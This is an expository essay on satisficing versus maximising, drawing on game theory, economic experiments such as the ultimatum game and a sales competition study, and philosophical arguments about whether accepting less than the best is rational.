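Someone can maximise on the basis of a false belief. If the seller is sure that her rival will bring 10 units, she should bring 7, even if he in fact brings 8. Equilibrium theory also assumes that players' beliefs about each other's choices are correct. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to what the others actually do, so nobody could gain by changing only her own choice.

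In this market, a seller's best response to a rival who brings *y* units is to bring (24 − *y*)/2. Both sellers are giving a best response only if each brings 8, and each then earns 64. Each would earn 72 if both brought 6, but this is not an equilibrium because either could raise her profit to 81 by switching to 9. Two satisficers who expect 6 units from each other and want a profit of at least 70 have no reason to switch.

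Güth and Kliemt use a two-player game to ask why players' beliefs should be correct. Each player chooses between a first and a second option. If both choose the first, one gets $10 and the other $20. If both choose the second, the amounts are reversed, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Both ways of matching are equilibria. If an instructor tells both players, in the same room, that rational players choose the first option, they will probably both do so. Without the instructor, each has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind, and can't work it out by maximising alone.

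Experiments show that players usually take only a few steps in reasoning about what the others think, what the others think they think, and so on. According to the Berlin School of Economics, Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler have shown that stopping early can be rational, for instance if a player believes that the others' reasoning is limited. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) models players who don't rely on beliefs about the others. These players try each action once, in reality or in their heads, and choose the one that turned out best.

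### When satisficers reach an equilibrium

In *Satisficing in strategic environments*, Güth, Levati and Ploner (2010) define satisficing for games with any finite number of players and let players choose "optimally" without assigning probabilities. Under special conditions, these players end up in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose there are no chance events and each player has a single belief about what the others will do, so that she has only one scenario and one aspiration level. If she is an optimal satisficer, she can't raise that level any further, so it equals the highest payoff she can get given her belief. She can achieve it only with a best response to that belief. If every player is an optimal satisficer with a correct belief, they all best respond to what the others actually do, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the market, each seller expects the other to supply 8 units and aspires to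 a payoff of 64, which she can earn only by supplying 8 units herself.

The result depends on each of these conditions. If the sellers aspire to 60 instead of 64, anything from 6 to 10 units is acceptable. If a seller considers all three columns of the table, then 7, 8 and 9 units are all prior-free optimal, and optimal satisficing doesn't determine which she should choose.

Chance events cause a further problem, because the players may not consider the same ones. Suppose the price is 24 minus the total if demand is strong and 18 minus the total if it is weak. One seller considers only strong demand and brings 10 units, while the other considers only weak demand and brings 4. Each correctly predicts what the other will bring and chooses the best response for the demand they expect ((24 − 4)/2 = 10 and (18 − 10)/2 = 4). But if they agreed on the probability of strong demand and maximised expected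 profit, they would bring equal amounts, whatever that probability was. The players are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of this kind only if they consider the same chance events, agree on their probabilities and use them to calculate expected utility, which makes them maximisers.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If he rejects the offer, both get nothing. They don't expect to meet again.

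Suppose the sum is €12. If both players care only about money and both know this, the responder will accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer one cent and keep €11.99. But Güth and Kliemt report that proposers generally offer more than a third of the sum, most often half. Responders frequently reject offers of up to a third, and nearly all accept half.

A proposer who doesn't know what the responder will accept might consider three offers and three possible minimum demands. The table shows what she would keep.

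| Offer | Responder demands at least €1 | At least €3 | At least €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | €10 | €0 | €0 |
| €4 | €8 | €8 | €0 |
| €6 | €6 | €6 | €6 |

If she maximises her expected money and thinks the three demands equally likely, she offers €6, because offers of €2, €4 and €6 bring her €3.33, €5.33 and €6 on average. If she thinks their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, she offers €4. A satisficer who wants at least €6 in every case also offers €6. One who wants €8 from the two less demanding responders, and accepts nothing from the third, offers €4. Generous offers are therefore compatible with both models and with pure selfishness.

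Güth and Kliemt sketch how a proposer might reach such an offer. She wants a large share but needs the responder to agree. Offering half would be safe and would suit her self-esteem, so she may stop there. If she goes on, she considers how little the responder would accept, settles on a simple fraction such as a third, and decides whether to risk it. Güth and Kliemt admit that they have little evidence for this sequence beyond its plausibility, and that its first step sounds rather like maximising under a constraint.

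Rejections are harder to explain. A responder who turns down €3 gives up certain money and has no further moves to consider. Güth and Kliemt describe him as having an aspiration level, say €4, that the offer doesn't meet. But the €0 he gets by rejecting doesn't meet it either. The aspiration explains why he is dissatisfied with €3, but explaining why he prefers nothing requires another motive, such as anger or pride.

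Equal offers can also emerge through learning, as Napel (2002) shows in a mathematical model of a simplified ultimatum game. Players adjust their aspirations with experience and switch actions when dissatisfied. In the long run they stop losing money to rejected offers, though the process doesn't favour any particular division. Players who are slow to lower their aspirations do better on average.

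### Does a taste for fairness rescue maximisation?

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal results. In a simple version of this idea, a player's utility is

*u* = own money − *a* × (difference between the two amounts).

If *a* is 0.6, an offer of €2 out of €12 has a utility of 2 − 0.6 × 8 = −2.8. Rejecting it has a utility of 0, so the responder maximises utility by rejecting it. He accepts an offer of €4, which has a utility of 1.6.

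The same function also predicts what he will do as a "dictator", who divides the money without needing anyone's agreement. Each euro he gives away reduces the difference by two euros, which is worth 1.2 to him, more than the euro he loses, so he shares equally. Any responder who rejects offers slightly above €3 must have an *a* greater than 0.5 and should also share equally as a dictator. If he keeps everything, this version of the theory is wrong about him, so it does more than redescribe his rejection. Fehr and Schmidt's own model has separate weights for having less than the other person and for having more, so someone's rejections no longer determine how he will share.

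Güth and Kliemt grant that the theory covers both roles and fits the general pattern of the data, but they object that people can produce fairly equal results without wanting equality. For instance, a responder may reject a low offer to punish the proposer. Punishment can't explain why dictators share, but people may have different motives in different roles. Güth and Kliemt think that identifying the real motive matters more than finding one that covers every case. Experiments in which a random device makes the offer can help identify the responder's motive, because someone who wants to punish greed then has nobody to punish, while someone who dislikes inequality should still reject a low offer.

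Results from the ultimatum game thus refute the combination of maximisation and pure selfishness, but not maximisation itself. A call for papers on boundedly rational behaviour in the journal *Games* excluded fairness models on the grounds that they are based on preferences and so belong to standard utility theory. But a fairness term that fits the data doesn't show that responders weigh money against inequality when they decide, since they may just reject any offer below a minimum they have in mind.

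### The sales competition experiment

Berninghaus and colleagues studied satisficing in a market like the one above, with 128 students at the University of Jena as the sellers. The computer put them in new pairs in each of 24 rounds. The price was 12, 24 or 48 minus the total quantity, depending on whether demand was weak, medium or strong, and each level of demand was equally likely. Each round, for each level of demand, participants chose a quantity from 0 to 20, guessed their rival's quantity, and stated a profit that would satisfy them.

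In the first 12 rounds, participants could continue only if their quantities would earn the profits they aspired to, assuming their guesses were right. In the other 12, the program still told them if an aspiration was out of reach, but they could ignore this.

Each round, the computer drew a level of demand and, with equal probability, paid participants either for an accurate guess or according to their aspirations. In the second case, a participant earned the profit she had aspired to if her actual profit reached it. Otherwise she earned the highest of her three stated aspirations that her actual profit reached, or nothing if it reached none.

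In the first half, participants stated three achievable aspirations at the first attempt in 77% of cases. When they had to revise something, about two-thirds of the changes were to aspirations, about 17% to quantities and about 17% to guesses. Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2011) later published the study as *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition*, and participants clearly relied more on adaptation than on search. Simon's satisficer searches for a while before he lowers his aspirations, but these participants mostly lowered theirs straight away, perhaps because this takes no calculation. They had little reason to change their guesses, since they had learned nothing new about their rivals.

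In each round of the second half, more than 60% of participants satisficed, although they no longer had to. Of the 128 participants, 61 satisficed in at least the last nine rounds, and 14 never did. When participants learned from the program that an aspiration was out of reach, they revised something in only 11% of cases.

This may understate how many participants understood the task, because the payment rule can reward unreachable aspirations. Suppose a participant is sure of earning 16 if demand is weak and 64 if it is medium, but thinks 192 and 256 are equally likely if it is strong.

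| Stated aspirations (weak, medium, strong) | Paid if weak | Paid if medium | Average paid if strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 64, 192 | 16 | 64 | 192 |
| 64, 192, 256 | 0 | 64 | 224 |

The second set brings her more on average, although two of its aspirations are out of reach. She gives up the small payment for weak demand and uses the lower aspirations to protect the larger payments. Average aspirations for weak demand did rise from 14 to 21 in the second half, and participants stated unachievable aspirations more often for weak and medium demand than for strong. Berninghaus and colleagues instead attribute this difference to participants taking more care when more money was at stake.

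The average quantities were close to the Nash equilibrium:

| Demand | Equilibrium quantity | Average quantity, second half | Average guess, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Medium | 8 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Strong | 16 | 15.7 | 14.5 |

Yet participants underestimated their rivals, and they chose the best response to all three of their own guesses in only about 10% of cases. The equilibrium therefore described the average well, but not how individuals chose. This test is strict, however. Missing the best quantity by one unit cost only one cent, so many of the other participants may have tried to maximise and come close.

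Slack is again more informative. Among participants who satisficed, 94% left slack for at least one level of demand, asking for less than their quantities and guesses would have earned them, and 70% did so for all three. They may have been allowing for errors in their guesses. *Satisficing and prior-free optimality in price competition* reports a follow-up in which participants could allow for such errors by stating several conjectures about their competitors. According to Berninghaus and colleagues, about 77% of these participants still left slack for at least one conjecture, so uncertainty about rivals probably doesn't fully explain it.

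### Satisficing equilibrium

Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for players who don't fully optimise. Each player *i* has a number *k<sub>i</sub>*, and an outcome is a satisficing equilibrium if every player's action is one of her *k<sub>i</sub>* best, given what the others do. If every *k<sub>i</sub>* is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

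Suppose the two sellers in our first market can bring only 6, 7 or 8 units. The first number in each cell is her profit and the second is his.

| | He brings 6 | He brings 7 | He brings 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She brings 6** | 72, 72 | 66, 77 | 60, 80 |
| **She brings 7** | 77, 66 | 70, 70 | 63, 72 |
| **She brings 8** | 80, 60 | 72, 63 | 64, 64 |

Whatever the other seller brings, bringing 8 is best, 7 second and 6 third, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to bring 8. If each *k<sub>i</sub>* is 2, all four combinations of 7 and 8 are satisficing equilibria. In one of them, both sellers bring 7 and earn 70 each, which is more than either earns in the Nash equilibrium.

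Some games have a satisficing equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium unless players randomise. In a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best response to any request above 11 is to ask for one shekel less, and the best response to 11 is 20, so no two requests are best responses to each other. Asking for 20 is the second-best response to any request above 11. If both players are content with either of their two best responses, 20 and 20 is an equilibrium, and so is 19 and 20.

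Participants in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment tended to ask for high amounts, which fits satisficing equilibrium if *k* is at most 4. But when *k* is 4, 15 of the 100 possible outcomes are equilibria. The standard equilibrium with randomisation also fits these data, so Pradelski and Tarbush designed other games in which the two theories make different predictions. They have not yet tested these games on people.

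Their main theorems concern games with many players, each with a limited number of actions:

- In nearly all such games, only a tiny proportion of outcomes are satisficing equilibria, even if players rule out nothing but their worst response.
- Nearly all such games have an equilibrium in which one player gives a second-best response and all the others give a best response. Only about 63% have a Nash equilibrium without randomisation.
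- If players from time to time switch to one of their *k<sub>i</sub>* best responses to what the others are currently doing, and every *k<sub>i</sub>* is at least 2, they almost always reach a satisficing equilibrium eventually.

"Nearly all" here means nearly all the ways of assigning preferences to the players, as if we drew their rankings at random. Preferences in real markets aren't drawn at random, so these percentages don't measure how often real games have an equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush also prove that an equilibrium must exist when the players' interests are nearly aligned, in a sense they define precisely.

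If 20 players have three actions each and rule out only the worst, about 0.03% of outcomes are equilibria on average, but that is still about a million outcomes. The theory doesn't predict which of them will occur.

Satisficing equilibrium describes a pattern of choices, whatever the players' intentions. Pradelski and Tarbush point out that a player need not know how her action ranks and may wrongly believe that it is the best. Someone who has time to examine only nine of her ten options, and picks the best of those, always ends up with one of her top two. She is an intentional maximiser, but she fits the theory with *k* = 2. Their efficient test finds the smallest values of *k<sub>i</sub>* consistent with a set of choices, but it can't show why people chose as they did.

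An intentional satisficer doesn't generally have a fixed *k* either. Suppose the seller can bring any whole number of units and wants a profit of at least 60. If her rival brings 6 units, nine different quantities are acceptable to her. If he brings 8, only five are, and if he brings 9, none is. Her aspiration level stays the same, but the number of quantities that meet it depends on how many units he brings.

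## Whether it is rational to accept less than the best

People accept less than the best in several ways, and each needs its own justification:

- They stop searching. A house seller accepts $200,000, although a higher offer might have come next week.
- They turn down something better. The seller has two firm offers, of $200,000 and $210,000, and takes the lower one, although taking either would cost her the same.
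- They choose although no option is best. Schmidtz imagines someone who must either fight for a cause he deeply believes in or stay with a family that needs him, and who can't rank the two.

Hardly anyone thinks it is always irrational to stop searching. Even a maximiser stops once the likely gain from another offer is too small to justify looking for it. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to turn down something better, and about what to do when no option is best.

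### Turning down the better offer

Schmidtz, like the philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks it would be irrational to take the $200,000. The argument has four premises:

1. A choice is irrational if the agent recognises clearly better reasons for choosing something else.
2. The seller prefers $210,000 to $200,000, which gives her a reason to take the higher offer.
3. The lower offer is good enough, but so is the higher one, so this is no reason to prefer the lower one.
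4. She has no other reason to prefer the lower offer, because both are firm and cost her the same.

The third premise is the important one. If the seller has only one offer, she can explain why she stops searching by saying that it is good enough, but if she has two satisfactory offers, this doesn't explain why she takes one rather than the other.

In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) defends people who knowingly choose less than the best for themselves. Suppose you have had a good lunch and are sitting at your desk next to a fridge full of free snacks. You know you would enjoy one, and you aren't dieting, too busy or worried about spoiling your dinner, but you leave the snacks alone because you are fine as you are. Or suppose a woman in a fairy tale has a single wish and asks for enough money for her family to live comfortably. She could have asked for more, and she sticks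 to her wish when the fairy asks whether she is sure. Slote thinks most of us wouldn't call either of you irrational.

This goes further than Simon, who wrote in 1959 that a firm with several satisfactory alternatives will choose the best of those it knows about. But even Slote doesn't argue that the seller should turn down the $210,000. In a footnote about a similar pair of offers, Slote writes that holding out for a higher price can look like "grubbing", but accepting a higher price already on the table does not. The seller also can't be sure that she will never need the extra $10,000, whereas we can assume that the woman in the fairy tale won't need more than she asked for.

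Slote in effect defends the woman by denying the fourth premise in her case. Her reason to prefer the smaller fortune is that the larger one is much more than she needs or cares about. Slote adds that we can choose rationally without any reason to prefer one option to another. According to a story he repeats, the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to go up the left staircase to a party instead of the right one. But this point doesn't help someone who turns down a better offer, because the seller has a reason to prefer $210,000, whereas Balfour had no reason to prefer either staircase.

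Slote also considers an objection based on Donald Davidson's definition of weakness of will, which is, roughly, intentionally doing one thing while believing that it would be better to do another. The woman admits that she would be better off with a larger fortune, so she may seem weak-willed. Slote replies that she is comparing the results of her choices, not the choices themselves. She can believe that asking for less was the best thing to do, just as someone who sacrifices herself for others can believe that she did the right thing.

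This answers the charge of weakness, but it also makes the woman look like a maximiser of a different kind. Slote's example shows that a rational person need not aim at her own greatest well-being, but an intentional maximiser need not either, since the overall value she maximises may include moderation or the welfare of others. The woman would be a counterexample only if she thought that asking for more was better all things considered and still saw nothing wrong with asking for less, and Slote doesn't describe her this way.

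In another of Slote's examples, a seller has a firm offer, and her estate agent advises her to wait a few days before accepting it, in case a better one comes. There is no risk that the buyer will withdraw, but she accepts at once because the price is good enough. Schmidtz doubts that we can trust our intuitions about such a case. We are used to a housing market in which it is risky to keep a buyer waiting, and we can't ignore this knowledge just because Slote stipulates that there is no risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, adds that a seller who has no use for more money could still give it to charity.

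### Satisficing as a means to a larger aim

Slote (2009) observes in *Two Views of Satisficing* that many economists and philosophers believe satisficing makes sense only where maximising is impossible or where satisficing in one matter helps us do as well as possible overall. Byron (1998) argues in *Satisficing and optimality* that if being rational just means finding suitable means to our ends, as many people think, we can't consistently accept satisficing as a separate standard.

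Only a larger aim could justify the seller in settling for less money. If her only end is a high price, the lower offer serves nothing she cares about. If she also has an end that the lower offer serves, such as selling to a family she likes, then accepting it may be the best means to her ends taken together.

Schmidtz takes the larger aim to be making one's life as a whole go as well as possible. Someone who looks for the best possible house, job or wardrobe is seeking what Schmidtz calls a local optimum. This can waste time in her life as a whole, because she also has children, friends and a career. She therefore limits each pursuit with a deadline, an aspiration level or both. If she set only a one-month deadline, she would look at houses for the full month even if she saw a perfectly good one on the first day. An aspiration level lets her stop once she finds that house and use the rest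 of the month for something else.

Starting a search too soon can be as wasteful as ending it too late. Someone who moves every time she hears of a slightly better house keeps paying the costs of moving and never has time to enjoy living anywhere. Schmidtz thinks the same is true of jobs and marriages, which bring some of their rewards only to people who have stopped looking for something better.

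Schmidtz distinguishes this kind of satisficing from Slote's moderation. Moderation is about how much someone wants, while satisficing is about how she pursues it. A satisficer can have a very immoderate aspiration level, such as being content only if she is a millionaire by thirty, and someone with modest wants can look for the best way to fulfil them.

This account explains why the seller may stop at $200,000 but should not turn down $210,000. Ending her search spares her worry and leaves her more time for the rest of her life, but she saves no time or worry by rejecting a higher offer she already has.

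### When no option is best

The objection to choosing a worse option assumes that one of the options is best, but in some choices there is always a better option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of "EverBetter Wine". The wine improves so fast that on any day he would do better to wait one more. If he never settles for less than he could have, he will never drink it. Schmidtz thinks the immortal should pick a day, such as New Year's Eve. The immortal can't show that this is better than New Year's Day, but picking some day is better than waiting forever. He could also set an aspiration level and drink the wine once it is as good as the best he has ever tasted.

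The man torn between his cause and his family has only two options, but no common scale on which to compare them. Schmidtz suggests that he can reject anything that would help neither, including endless hesitation, and that he may then simply have to pick one. Aspiration levels are less useful here than in the wine example, because there may be no option that is good enough for both his family and his cause.

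Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing* (2015), argues that most of the time we are in situations with no best option. The paper starts with a dilemma for defenders of satisficing. If they think any good enough option is rational just because it is good enough, they have to approve of someone who picks the worse of two ice creams that have the same price and are equally fattening. If they approve of satisficing only in some circumstances, they have to name them, and a maximiser can usually explain why those circumstances matter. For example, we don't think someone must go back and exchange her ice cream because the shop has just received a better one, and a maximiser can explain this by the trouble it would take. Maximisers can also recommend satisficing as a way to save effort in deciding, or allow some leeway where preferences are incomplete.

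Tenenbaum therefore looks for "proper" satisficing, which would be rational even if it did not help anyone to maximise. The main example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing, but can't sing while she trains. At any moment she would rather sing for another second than train, and one second makes no noticeable difference to her training. But if she decides this way every time, she will never be fit for the marathon, which she herself finds unacceptable. Her decisions are irrational taken together, even though no single one is.

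According to Tenenbaum, Mary can't solve this by singing for the longest time that still allows her to run the marathon, because there is no such time, or at least none that she could know. She should do enough singing for someone who is also training, and enough training for someone who also sings. Both aims are vague but achievable. Tenenbaum concludes that even a perfectly rational agent with unlimited time to calculate would have to satisfice in such cases. If this is right, a theory that is only about means and ends can allow for satisficing.

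A maximiser might reply that tiny losses still count, even if Mary can't notice the effect of a single second of training. Suppose that 300 hours of training would give her a 90% chance of finishing the marathon, while no training would give her no chance. Each hour then adds an average of 0.3 percentage points to her chance, and she can ask whether an hour of singing is worth more to her than that.

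To answer this question, Mary needs an exchange rate between singing and running. Tenenbaum doubts that having both ends is enough to give her one. A researcher could construct one by asking her to choose between many hypothetical combinations of singing and training, but her answers might not reflect any stable attitude. So the argument depends less on how vague her ends are than on whether she can say how much one is worth in terms of the other. She has an overall value to maximise only if she can, and in that case she may as well maximise it.

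The seller with two firm offers is in a different position from the immortal and Mary. She can compare the offers easily, and Tenenbaum agrees that it would be "obviously irrational" for her to take the lower one if nothing else is at stake.

### Deciding how long to deliberate

Many defences of satisficing appeal to the effort it saves, but a maximiser who tries to account for this effort faces a regress. Suppose the investor whose best risky investment is 30 can either put in 20 on a hunch or spend an hour working out the best amount. Following the hunch is only as bad for her as losing 0.06 for certain, so the calculation isn't worth an hour of her time, but she can't know this for certain until she has done it. She could first estimate how much she would gain from the calculation, but this also takes time, so she would have to decide whether the estimate is worthwhile, and so on. She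 can never begin if she has to settle every such question first.

Thorstad discusses this regress together with another paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A satisficing traveller wants a hotel room for less than $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. Satisficing is a sensible way to save time, but it leads her to reject an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and to book a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. She seems to have acted irrationally by following a rational procedure. The economist Frank Knight accepted this conclusion in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth.

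Thorstad rejects two ways out of the paradox. The first, which he attributes to Simon and most researchers on bounded rationality, is to call an action rational whenever it results from a suitable way of deliberating. Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the correct answer is 5. It may be reasonable to trust quick answers in general, since checking every one would take too long, but someone who bets on 10 cents has made a bad bet.

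The second response is to lower the standard, so that an action is rational if its results are good enough. Thorstad objects that people who learn of a better option often withdraw their choice, which they would have no reason to do if good enough results were all that mattered.

Thorstad proposes instead that we judge the action and the deliberation separately, and hold both to a maximising standard. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility. Satisficing is a rational way to choose a room if no other way has a higher expected utility, counting the time and effort of choosing. The traveller therefore deliberated rationally and booked the wrong room. Thorstad thinks that in most contexts the quality of her deliberation deserves at least as much attention as the quality of her choice.

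He deals with the regress in the same way. The traveller has to choose a room, choose how to choose it, and perhaps decide how much thought to give that second choice. Each is a separate problem with its own best solution, and she doesn't have to solve them all at once. She also faces only the problems where she really has options, which for most people probably means the first few levels.

This solves the regress as a problem about standards, because there can be a best length of time to deliberate even if nobody has calculated it. But the investor still has to decide when to start and stop calculating, and at some point she must do this without having calculated that it is best. Thorstad suggests that people often rely on feelings that arise while they deliberate. Schmidtz compares thinking about one's life to sleeping, which most of us do when we need to, without calculating for how long.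 We start when our plans conflict, and stop when we have resolved the conflict or when it is time to make dinner. An intentional maximiser can do the same, but then she isn't maximising when she decides how long to think.

The philosopher Jon Elster argued that at some level we should stop deliberating and act, and that satisficing is the way to do this. Thorstad replies that the regress can arise for a satisficer too, because she has to choose her aspiration levels, the order in which she looks at options, and a rule for revising her levels, and she can deliberate about each choice. The traveller could spend an evening studying hotel prices before settling on $150, and could first deliberate about whether this was worth an evening.

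Thorstad is right that an aspiration level doesn't remove the question, but the satisficer can stop asking it more easily. A seller who needs $15,000 to repay a loan doesn't have to think about where to set her level. The traveller may choose $150 because she paid about that much last year, and if this seems good enough, her aim doesn't require her to look for a better figure. The maximiser's aim gives her a reason to keep looking, since a better method of deciding might exist. The satisficer's advantage is only that she can stop without going against her own aim. She may still set a bad level, and the traveller will waste her time looking for a room at $150 if hotels in this city start at $200.

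### When simple rules do better

So far, the case for satisficing has mostly been that it saves time and effort in exchange for a somewhat worse result. Artinger and colleagues accept that optimisation sets the standard under risk. But they argue that under uncertainty, or when a problem is intractable, a satisficer may get better results than someone who uses a more complex method, even if thinking took no time or effort.

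Their explanation relies on a standard result in statistics, which divides the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is a systematic error, such as always guessing too low. Variance comes from estimating a method's numbers from limited data, since a different sample would have given different numbers. Noise is the part of the error that nobody could have predicted. A simple rule may have more bias than a complex one, but it often has less variance because there is less to estimate.

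For example, when offers to the piano seller range from 0 to 100 and each costs her 2, her best acceptance level is 80. Now suppose she doesn't know the highest possible offer and has seen only two offers for similar pianos. She estimates the top of the range as one and a half times the higher of the two, which is correct on average, and works out the acceptance level that would be best if her estimate were right.

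| Higher of the two offers | Estimated top of the range | Acceptance level | Left on average after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 44.5 | 68.6 |
| 60 | 90 | 71.0 | 78.6 |
| 66.7 | 100 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 80 | 120 | 98.1 | −5.7 |
| 90 | 135 | 111.8 | Never sells |

A satisficer who accepts any offer of at least 70 is left with 78.3 on average. The maximiser does better only if the higher of the two offers she has seen is between about 59 and 72, which happens about one time in six. About one time in three, she sets her minimum above 100 and waits for an offer that can't come.

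The comparison is a little unfair to the maximiser, who could revise her estimate as new offers arrive and allow for the chance that it is wrong. It also assumes that the satisficer has a suitable aspiration level. If the satisficer had wanted 110, she would never have sold the piano either, unless she lowered her level. A simple rule avoids the errors of estimation only if its aspiration level is based on something more reliable than the same two offers.

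Artinger and colleagues report many comparisons with real data. In one of them, Thomas Åstebro and Samir Elhedhli (2006) predicted which early-stage ventures would succeed commercially. Their rule classifies a venture as promising if it has more than a certain number of good features and fewer than a certain number of bad ones. All features count equally, so there are no weights to estimate. The rule predicted correctly in 83% of cases, compared with 79% for a linear model.

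A difference of four percentage points in one set of ventures is modest, but other studies found similar results. One tested a rule called take-the-best, which compares two options by the most reliable feature on which they differ and ignores the rest. Across 20 datasets, on subjects from school dropout rates to property prices, multiple regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new ones more accurately. We would expect this if regression had partly fitted chance patterns in the sample.

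Simple rules don't always predict better than statistical models. Some companies assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for a certain time won't buy again. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) set out to show that a statistical model could do better, but found that the rule predicted as well or better. However, *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts using MCMC, maximum likelihood, and heuristics* found that versions of the same model predicted future purchases, active customers and the best customers more accurately than simple rules.

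The advantage of simple rules also shrinks as data accumulate. In a study of 63 data sets, they did well when there were few cases to learn from, but their advantage vanished with larger samples. For some problems, though, the sample needed is very large. Dividing money equally among 25 assets ignores past returns, yet a standard model that uses them to calculate the best portfolio would need about 250 years of data to do better.

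These studies support satisficing less directly than they may seem to. Dividing money equally among assets involves no aspiration level, so its success is evidence for simple rules but not for satisficing in particular. Most of the comparisons also concern stable situations in which researchers could list the relevant features in advance and learn from past cases, rather than situations in which nobody can foresee what might happen. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that the division of error into bias and variance assumes a stable population. They rightly argue that when the world changes, an optimal solution to a simplified model is not guaranteed to be optimal in reality, but a simple rule has no such guarantee either.

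A maximiser can accept all these results. If counting good and bad features gives the best predictions, an investor who wants the best predictions should count features. *We Are Optimizers* similarly argues that people who satisfice can still be optimisers, because satisficing can be a means to the best overall result and an optimal decision need not be perfect in every respect.

The reply is correct that Artinger and colleagues prefer whichever method is more accurate or profitable. Their results therefore can't show that we should be content with less. But they deny that anyone could find the best method by calculation, since that would require knowing the process that generates the data. We can only try several methods and see which does best on new cases.

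The reply also leaves open what a person using the method intends. An investor may count features because she believes no other method would earn her more. She then maximises in choosing a method, although she satisfices in judging each venture. Another investor may count features because her returns have been good enough. Artinger and colleagues describe a theory by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which firms behave like this second investor. The firms keep a routine as long as its results stay above an aspiration level, and look for a new one only when results fall below it.
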